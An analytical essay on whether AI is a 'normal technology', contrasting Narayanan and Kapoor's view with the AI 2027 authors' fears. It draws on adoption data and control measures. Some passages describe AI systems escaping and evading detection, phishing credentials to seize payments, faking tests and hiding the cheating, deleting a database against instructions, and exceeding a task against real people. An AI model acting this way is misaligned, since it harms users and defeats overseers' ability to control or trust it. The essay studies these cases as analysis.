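# AI as Normal Technology and the Objection That AI Could Seize Power

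## Two ways an AI system could come to hold power

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether people would have to give an AI system power before it could do catastrophic harm, or whether it could take that power without permission. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the more reassuring position, the normal technology view. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, that people and institutions shape and slow its effects, and that people can keep control of it. Critics raise the seizure objection. They argue that a capable system acting against its makers' intentions would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it, because theft, intrusion and deception don't require the victim's consent.

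### The parties

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute on 15 April 2025. Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, and Kapoor was a doctoral candidate when they wrote it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They added there that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. Their position has stayed broadly the same since. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and described training well-behaved models as only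 one part of a broad set of defences.

The best-known opposing picture, *AI 2027*, was published on 3 April 2025, twelve days before the essay. It is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research until its systems surpass all humans at all tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote it with forecaster Eli Lifland, Center for AI Policy founder Thomas Larsen, Harvard student Romeo Dean and blogger Scott Alexander. They called the 2027 date roughly their median guess and thought events could run about five times slower or faster. Kokotajlo's view has changed little since then. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he puts the chance of an explosion in AI capability before 2029 that yields systems more competent than any human expert above 50%.

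Ajeya Cotra shares much of that worry. In April 2025 she was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. When Robert Wiblin interviewed her, he noted that she had placed third among 413 participants in forecasting AI developments. Cotra and Narayanan debated their differences face to face in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, which contains some of the clearest statements of what would change each of their minds.

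### What the terms mean

*AI 2027* opens with a personal assistant that can order a burrito and checks with its user before paying. This simple example is enough to distinguish the terms the dispute depends on.

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries. Power is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on access and resources as well as capability. For example, an AI assistant may be able to read a menu and fill in an order form, but it can't get a burrito delivered without a delivery account or payment card. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing about AI risk has wrongly used the word "intelligence" for both capability and power. The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), takes its title from this distinction.

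Granted authority means access, resources or decisions that people knowingly hand to an AI system. A user who saves a card in the assistant's settings has granted it authority to spend, but one who types the card number into a fake login page has not, although they still lose the money. Someone who clicks through a permissions screen without reading it falls in between.

Deployment is making a system available for use, inside or outside the company that built it. If the assistant's developer gives its own staff access six months before customers, it has deployed the assistant as soon as the staff can use it. Deployment can therefore happen in a day. Diffusion is the social process by which use spreads and organisations change to exploit a technology, and it takes far longer.

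An AI system is misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, someone sends a robot to the shop to get paperclips "as quickly as possible", and the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Nobody in this example intends harm, unlike in cases of misuse, where a person with bad intentions directs the system.

Human control is people's ability to direct, limit, correct or stop an AI system, whether or not it is aligned. The request to confirm a purchase and a low spending limit on the card are both forms of control. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference address, Narayanan compared future office work to operating a crane, where the machine does the heavy lifting and the person stays in charge. Control and alignment can vary independently. With a twenty-dollar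 limit, even a badly misaligned assistant is only a nuisance. A well-aligned assistant with no limit may never cause trouble, but its owner is relying entirely on its good behaviour.

Here, verbs such as "try", "take" and "deceive" describe what a system does. Neither side's argument depends on the system having feelings or consciousness.

### Grant, seizure and the cases in between

Suppose a company's finance director lets an AI system handle payments to suppliers. For the first few months, the system only drafts payments, and a clerk approves each one. Then it pays small invoices by itself, and after a year without serious mistakes, the director raises the limit. The system can now move a great deal of money, and the company gave it that power through several separate decisions.

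Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to reach important positions this way. They argue that a system will have had to perform reliably where less was at stake long before an organisation lets it make consequential decisions. The paperclip robot would fail at that earlier stage, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

Such grants could become very large, and the people making them may not feel free to refuse. Cotra described to Narayanan a future in which humans are chief executives in name but let AI make the decisions, because every competing firm does so. He agreed that the world is heading there gradually, over decades, and said he was not sure it was a safety risk. She also asked how he would view AI companies internally letting their systems run procurement and move significant sums. He said this would be strong evidence and would substantially change his views. So he treats the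 pace of these grants as something people can observe, and does not assume it will always be slow.

A system with no access to the same company's payments could search social media for the names of people in the accounts department, write one of them a convincing message that appears to come from the bank, collect the password the employee types in, and log on. Narayanan and Kapoor describe nearly this sequence, with a human criminal directing the AI, to show that no single step looks malicious by itself. The seizure case differs only in that there is no criminal, and the system combines the steps itself to pursue an objective its developer never intended.

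In both stories, the system ends up able to make the same payments from the same accounts. In the seizure case, though, it got that access without a trial period, and no one in the company knows there is any access to revoke.

Slow adoption does not protect against this route. Kapoor and Narayanan, who defend the normal technology view, came close to saying this in May 2026, when they wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They had human attackers in mind, and in their view the outcome then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. But their observation does not depend on the attacker being human.

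Most realistic cases would probably mix the two routes. Suppose a company gives a system a mailbox so that it can chase overdue invoices, and the system finds and uses a payments password that an employee sent there months earlier. The company granted the system access to the mailbox, and the system used that access to take control of payments. In a sense every seizure has to begin with some granted access, because an AI system runs on computers that somebody supplies, usually with some connection to the outside. The useful question is therefore how much power a system could take when it has been granted only a little access.

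*AI 2027* places the starting point inside the developer, OpenBrain. Its safety team finds that a model named Agent-2, if it escaped from the company, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. The finding concerns the model's capability, not whether it would "want" to do this, and the scenario leaves in doubt how well the model would fare over the following weeks. OpenBrain decides against a public release but continues to use Agent-2 for its own research. The model therefore keeps whatever access that work requires, and withholding it from the public does little to reduce the risk of escape.

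This is fiction, and it is evidence only of what its authors find plausible. But Narayanan told Cotra that people should assume every model can escape and reproduce itself, partly to be cautious, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult. The two sides disagree about what would happen to such a system after it escaped.

### From capability to power, and from power to loss of control

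Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about advanced AI as a causal chain in which increasing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. They expect capability to keep rising, so they do not propose to prevent catastrophe by limiting it, and that leaves two places in the chain to intervene.

One step is from capability to power. The task here is to stop even a very capable system from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe, for instance by giving it only the access its job requires. The other step is from power to loss of control. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, aims to keep a system that already holds great power from acting against human interests.

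Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) assume a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, and so rely entirely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to stop AI systems from acquiring power, and they doubt that alignment can be the main safeguard. The organisers of Bankless' *AI DEBATE* between Kokotajlo and Narayanan also billed capability versus power as the crux.

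The contrast is less stark than the diagram suggests. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* camp's reply to the essay, published by AI Futures Project, calls control an important part of a safety plan while AI remains close to human level, chiefly because it gives people time to find something better. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published by Asterisk in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give it enough power to be catastrophic if it is. Both camps therefore support intervening at the step from capability to power.

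The two sides disagree about how long controls other than alignment would work. The three *AI 2027* authors expect these controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so they regard alignment as extremely important for strong AGI. The statement describes strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but put more trust in the other controls.

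The diagram's single arrow from capability to power also omits the difference between being granted power, as when a finance director raises a system's payment limit, and seizing it, as when a system steals a password. A measure that stops one may not stop the other. Withholding permission prevents the grant, but only security, or a system that does not attempt the theft, prevents the seizure. Alignment therefore matters at this step too, because it affects whether a system tries to do what it is capable of.

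The order of events can also differ. In the mailbox case, people lose a little control when the system uses a password that nobody meant it to have, while it still has hardly any power. It gains power later, and people may then suffer a larger loss of control. A chain in which each step happens once, in a fixed order, describes this case rather badly, though it describes the granting of authority fairly well.

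### Why the answer matters

If people must grant power in stages, they can correct their errors between stages. If a payments system with a five-hundred-dollar limit pays the wrong supplier, the company loses at most five hundred dollars, and the director learns not to raise the limit. If a system can take power, the mistake that reveals the danger could also leave people unable to correct it. A system might behave well in every test and cause harm only once it had enough power to do so, a possibility that researchers call deceptive alignment.

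Cotra expects that if AI systems need large amounts of real-world data for each kind of job, the main harms will appear first in smaller forms, with "many chances to iterate against them". She fears that development could instead be close to what she calls the "one-shot" end of the spectrum, where AI systems gain very general abilities before people have experience with weaker versions.

However, people may get more than one chance to prevent a seizure of power, because weak systems may try and fail, and people can learn from the failures. Narayanan relies on this when he says that exposure to weaker models lets society build up an "immune system" whose defences grow along with the models. Grants of power can also be hard to reverse. A company whose rivals all rely on AI management might find it very hard to take back a grant, even if it made the grant openly and gradually. Much depends on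 how large the first successful seizure would be and whether smaller attempts came before it.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argues that the most urgent disputes over AI policy stem from disagreement about whether AI is a normal technology. Governments cannot easily compromise between the two views because, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain, the remedies for one set of risks can increase the other. Restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a system that could seize power, but it also concentrates power in those companies, which worsens the risks that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about most. Making open models widely available helps society build defences and absorb shocks, but if their critics are right, it could also release a system that nobody can stop.

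## Why AI's effects may wait for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that after people give AI some power, they will have plenty of time to correct mistakes before giving it more. They think AI's effects will arrive gradually even if capabilities keep advancing fast. When some readers took disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 as support for the normal technology view, the two replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that those readers had probably misunderstood it.

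### Four stages and what slows them

The argument adapts diffusion-of-innovations theory, an established account of how new technologies spread. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often treat as one. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation means turning those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion follows as use spreads and organisations change. The table follows the version in Kapoor and Narayanan's World Bank slides, which use software as the example.

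| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standardised tests) | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials comparing people with and without the product | Unreliable performance, and the work of fitting a model to a real job |
| Adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
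| Diffusion | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The argument depends least on the limits on invention. Narayanan and Kapoor point to some, including the field's decades-long neglect of neural networks, the technique behind today's systems. But they say their conclusion would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because a better model would still have to be built into products and adopted.

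Innovation takes longer than it looks because turning a model into a product takes a lot of further work. Social media recommender systems run on general machine-learning models, but engineers still write something like a million lines of code around them. Test scores can hide this remaining work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but a lawyer's job involves much more than answering exam questions, and the parts that call for judgement are the hardest to test. Much of what employees know is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it inside each industry, or even each company, and companies are often reluctant to share the data.

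Anyone may be able to use a new product the day it is released, but people need time to change their routines and learn when to trust it. Reorganising a whole industry takes longest. Narayanan said in his July 2026 conference address, published on AI as Normal Technology, that this reorganisation takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

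### Factories, hospitals and cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. They cite the economic historian Paul A. David, who found that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced only the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they used electricity to deliver power wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around the production line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

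Electric motors failed as drop-in replacements for steam engines, and Narayanan compares this to the hope that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions) will be "drop-in replacements" for employees. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because using AI can be as simple as opening a browser, while factory owners had to rebuild their factories. The AI Futures Project argues that AI is nearly trivial to fit into existing work, because a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. That should make adoption faster than it was for electricity. But reorganising factories around electricity took 40 years, and it is harder to say whether firms can get most of AI's benefit without reorganising too.

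Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their own earlier research for decisions where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of predictive optimisation, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict something about a person and bases a decision on the prediction. For example, a court might estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, or a welfare agency whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the design behind current language models.

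"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason for the lag. Its example is a tool that Epic, a company that makes hospital records software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. That input made the tool look good on old records but didn't help with patients who hadn't yet been diagnosed. Errors of this kind are hard to spot in a complex model with many inputs, which gives hospitals and regulators a reason to prefer simple models.

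The sepsis case is better evidence that caution is wise than that institutions are cautious, because hospitals were already using the tool when its failures came to light. The AI Futures Project objects instead that the whole list reflects the 2010s and is now out of date. A hospital that bought a prediction tool in those years needed meetings, a contract, technicians and training sessions. A doctor can ask a language model for an opinion without any of these, so the technology can spread through a hospital without an official decision.

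### The gap between capability and reliability

Delays can also occur before a product is ready to adopt, as they did with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after a few hours of training. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, which developers used to improve the technology further. This took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only gradually with each round.

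Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the capability-reliability gap. A system can often do a task, but not reliably enough to do it unsupervised. They expect the gap to close mainly through experience of real work, but people will limit that experience where errors are harmful or expensive. Booking travel is much less dangerous than driving, for example, but few customers want to pay for flights an agent books by mistake while it learns.

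The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. In its view, self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, and that ratio could change. Cotra made a related suggestion to Narayanan, that AI's unreliability might come from one or two missing abilities, above all noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. If AI systems reached human level at those, developers might not have to improve reliability job by job. Narayanan replied that he thought a long delay was most likely, but that it was "not logically required". He said that one piece of evidence against his view would be a system that learned a real-world skill like driving or wedding planning almost entirely in a lab.

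The historical cases make slow progress a sensible default, but they can't rule out a technology that learns faster than earlier ones did.

### Counting users and counting hours

Narayanan and Kapoor say that even outside dangerous work, adoption is slower than popular accounts suggest. They cite an August 2024 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. It made headlines for finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. But most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

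Workers used AI for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 12 to 84 minutes per worker, averaged over everyone, including people who never used AI. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each end of that range is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, which amounts to assuming that AI makes an hour of assisted work about 25% more productive.

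Narayanan and Kapoor say that generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer did, depending on the measure. Going by the same survey, generative AI reached 40% of people in two years, while the PC had reached only 20% three years after it entered the mass market. But this comparison doesn't account for hours of use, or for the fact that a computer was a major purchase while a chatbot can be free.

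### The thesis restated

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor summarized their position as the claim that a long chain of events connects an increase in AI capability to its effect on society. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape what happens. Because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, a system can't escape them by improving its own design. In one of Narayanan's examples, an AI system might design a cancer drug quickly, but the clinical trials would still often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

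Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits are external and also that they should be, so their claim is partly a recommendation. People could choose to relax some of the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

Deployment can be almost instant, so slow adoption mainly delays the effects that require many people to change how they work. It gives much less protection against an attacker, who doesn't have to wait for those changes.

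### Is AI spreading slowly?

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. According to the AI Futures Project, AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, finds the medical figure believable. He and a growing number of his colleagues enter treatment plans and ask the model to check for red flags. The AI Futures Project considers this a deeper use of AI than a sepsis score, and says it has mostly bypassed institutions.

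Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". They focus on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Even in high-risk professions, most tasks are mundane. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this use more serious but still reasonable. Even an unreliable model can help a doctor catch errors, and doctors remain subject to malpractice law and professional codes.

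The gap between 76% and 12% is too large to be due to chance. The surveys must have sampled different kinds of doctors or counted different things, perhaps because "clinical decisions" can include looking up a drug dose as well as questioning a diagnosis. Neither percentage measures how often doctors followed the advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger example in ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the appropriate model automatically, and use of the thinking models quickly rose dramatically. Users' habits had slowed adoption for a year, until a change in the product largely removed that barrier.

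The AI Futures Project also rejects time spent using a technology as a measure of its importance. It points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. It adds that the boldest adopters will determine the pace of change. It is thinking mainly of AI companies, governments and armed forces, and national surveys of workers provide little information about them.

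### What the 2026 figures favour

The survey behind the 40% figure has continued, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses it to compare late 2024 with the second quarter of 2026. The share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. AI assisted 6.3% of work hours, up from 4.1%, and workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of their hours, up from 1.6%. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives a broader measure from the same survey, which also counts users who had not used AI that week. By that measure, the share reached 45.2% in May 2026.

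Measured the same way, the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rose by about half in a little over a year and a half, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3%. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains that respondents choose from brackets such as one to four hours a day, and the published number is the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals that their answers allow. The 3.5% at the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted was not calculated this way, so it is not comparable with the 6.3%.

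Most of that increase came from new users. If people who used AI in a given week worked average hours, they used it for about 15% of their working time in late 2024 and 16% in 2026. The time saved per assisted hour did not rise either, at about 39% of the hour at the start and 35% at the end, although AI models improved greatly in between. These ratios are rough and based on self-reports, but they fit the claim that better models do not translate directly into better results at work.

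Use is also limited within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the share passed 70% in only one occupation in six and for no individual task. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's summary of the study, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), adds that the share reached half for fewer than 3% of tasks.

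Bick and colleagues also checked earlier predictions of which jobs AI could affect most against actual adoption. The predictions explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption among occupations, depending on the prediction. Clerical workers used AI less than predicted, possibly because of compliance and privacy rules, and liability may hold back its use in care and safety work. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But people who had learned to use AI for one task tended to use it for others, so the researchers think adoption could deepen as people gain experience.

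Other surveys disagree about levels but give a similar picture:

- Kemp, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, reports that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% used it daily. Writing and searching were the commonest uses, and only 16% of users turned to it for automation. The share whose organisation had integrated AI rose from 41% to 47% in a single quarter.
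- Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, gives a lower figure for regular use, 28% of employees at least weekly, from a two-year study that Gallup conducted with two other organisations.
- The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts use at home or work at 62% in May 2026, with only a quarter of users active every day. It also notes one research team that found a fall in use at work.

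Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were using it in their jobs. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since a count of firms gives a tiny business the same weight as a huge one. Still, the difference supports the AI Futures Project, because it is what one would expect if many employees had started using AI without waiting for their employers.

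On the whole, the 2026 figures favour Narayanan and Kapoor's reading of the economy. Access is broad, but AI still assists only about one work hour in sixteen. The figures don't show whether the full process will take years or decades. The share of assisted hours would reach half in about eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, but in around three decades if it kept adding the same number of percentage points each year. A year and a half of data is too little to tell which pattern it is following. The AI Futures Project is also right that a count of hours would miss a single consultation with serious consequences.

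### The assistant test

In April 2025 Cotra proposed a more direct test. She asked Narayanan how he would react if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. He said it would "definitely be a big shift". He recalled that many people had expected such agents within a week of GPT-4's release and had then run into about half a dozen barriers. Besides unreliability, he named cost, trouble understanding context, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message for the agent to follow. If developers overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how they had done it so fast.

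The most relevant measurements come from his own group. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. They measured reliability separately from accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes. Their overall score combines three properties:

- consistency, or whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
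- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results.

They scored safety separately, because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are, the researchers take its success rate on each task over repeated runs, *p*, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. An ordinary benchmark would report 70% both for an agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks and for one that has a 70% chance on every task. On the consistency measure, the first agent scores 1, and a company can safely give it the tasks it handles well. The second scores only 0.16, and nobody can know in advance which of its attempts will fail.

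Accuracy rose sharply over the 24 months, but Narayanan said in July 2026 that overall reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues also list failures outside the laboratory. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Narayanan concluded that, for the time being, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without human involvement. An assistant that books flights and answers email unsupervised would arguably need all three.

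By that standard, the big shift had not happened by July 2026. But the evidence is indirect, and Narayanan is assessing a test of his own theory. The study did not test a personal assistant on a real inbox, and it left out deliberate attacks such as prompt injection. It also could not include models released since. The researchers said consistency and predictability most needed work. Predictability is close to the ability to notice one's own errors, which Cotra thought might be missing. If she is right about that ability's importance, reliability could improve much faster than it did over those 24 months.

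## Why people may decide how much power AI gets

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will decide how much power even very capable AI systems get, because organisations give important work only to systems that have already done less important work well. Their case for safety does not depend on AI staying unreliable. It could hold even if AI spread much faster than the 2026 surveys suggest, as long as organisations kept testing systems before trusting them.

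### The robot sent for paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor are answering a famous thought experiment about misalignment, in which someone gives an AI system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system takes the goal literally and acquires money, influence and control of other people's resources because these would help it make more. Once it is powerful enough, it turns everything into paperclips, including the things people need to survive.

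In "AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the paperclip story leaves out the period in which people would get to know the system. In their example, a robot sent out for paperclips breaks traffic laws or tries to steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it after that first errand, so it would never get to run a paperclip factory. Narayanan and Kapoor call this "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology".

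"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that a system that pursues a badly chosen goal too literally tends to be useless before it is dangerous. For example, a program meant to win a boat race learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the course.

The argument assumes that the robot's fault will show while little is at stake, that someone will notice it, and that the owner will mind enough to stop using the robot. It also assumes that good behaviour on errands predicts good behaviour in more important jobs.

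The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, had an experience close to the robot story in 2026. In August it reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during a cybersecurity test and taken sustained action against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. This is the shutdown and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But the agents acted against real people while they were still being tested, so the early stage was not as harmless as the argument requires.

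Owners also don't always stop using or selling an AI that misbehaves. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites Anthropic's own account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a released model that often cheated on hard programming problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. MIRI campaigns against the development of more powerful AI, so it has a reason to collect bad cases, but this one shows that a known fault need not keep a product off the market, presumably because an assistant that sometimes cheats can still be worth paying for.

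Staged trust describes careful organisations better than hasty ones, some of which barely test at all. The AI Futures Project points to the social media site X, which released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, in 2025. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company withdrew it briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention similar lapses, such as an early Bing chatbot whose developers apparently had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. They note that these were not highly consequential uses. That is a fair reply, since a chatbot that insults people could be said to be failing at an early stage. It is harder to say this of the chatbot New York City offered to businesses, which told them to break the law. Narayanan and Kapoor cite that case as a warning against governments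 moving too fast.

### Why organisations would want to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason companies keep AI under control. A poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using, so companies can't profit from it. Where the market gives too little incentive, Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation and legal liability to make failure expensive.

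"AI as Normal Technology" argues that discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is to train a model well and leave safety decisions to it, and the other is to have a person approve everything it does. In the earlier example of a company whose AI system pays its suppliers, the company loses much of the benefit of automation if a clerk has to approve every payment. The clerk may start approving payments without reading them, or a competitor may do without a clerk and charge less.

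Between these extremes are methods that engineers already use for other machines and software:

- Auditors can examine the system before the company adopts it and at intervals afterwards.
- A monitor can watch the payments and call a person when one looks unusual.
- A fail-safe can stop all payments when something goes wrong.
- The company can restrict the system to the accounts it needs.
- It can make actions reversible, for instance by holding each payment for a day.

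Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Afterwards, the authorities introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

People would have to design and run these controls, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that such work will be a growing share of human jobs. They compare this change to the Industrial Revolution. Most work was once manual, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. People will also have to specify what they want from AI systems, which is surprisingly hard, as anyone who has outsourced a software project knows. Companies will always be tempted to cut out these people and let AI do jobs from start to finish, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the added safety risk to act as a natural check.

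The check works only if the company itself would suffer from an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, and note that competition has often made companies neglect safety. Clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat operators did so because much of the harm fell on workers and customers who could not easily judge the danger. The two authors think such races end when regulation forces companies to bear the cost of accidents. They are less worried about races between countries, because most accidents from a country's unsafe AI will happen at home. They compare this to nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons.

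Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge two large gaps in this reassurance. They leave out military AI, and they accept that a very powerful company could cause a disaster before the market punished it, for instance if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. They regard the company's size as the bigger problem in that case, which is one reason they want to keep control of AI decentralised.

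### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety is good for business comes from four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reportedly had a strong safety culture, expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and lost its licence, and when the essay appeared it was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla had also been aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but they said it was not yet clear how much its attitude would cost the company. They believe that safety helped to cause these outcomes, and that the threat of losing a licence kept pressure on all four companies.

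By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities and still expanding in steps, from closed courses to phased tests on public roads. But its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also restricted freeway driving elsewhere. According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, it then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

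The ban supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because a regulator took back a power it had granted. But the history of the fault casts doubt on the idea that a system earns trust by passing each stage. Waymo stopped freeway driving in May because its cars were entering closed sections, and *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported in July that it was resuming. By November the problem was back. Federal investigators are also investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane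 incidents. But a system that is safer than people on average can still have a fault that its makers wrongly think they have fixed.

Tesla fits the theory less well. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, a car without a conventional steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had itself certified that the car met safety standards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into the basis for that certification only once the service was running that day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

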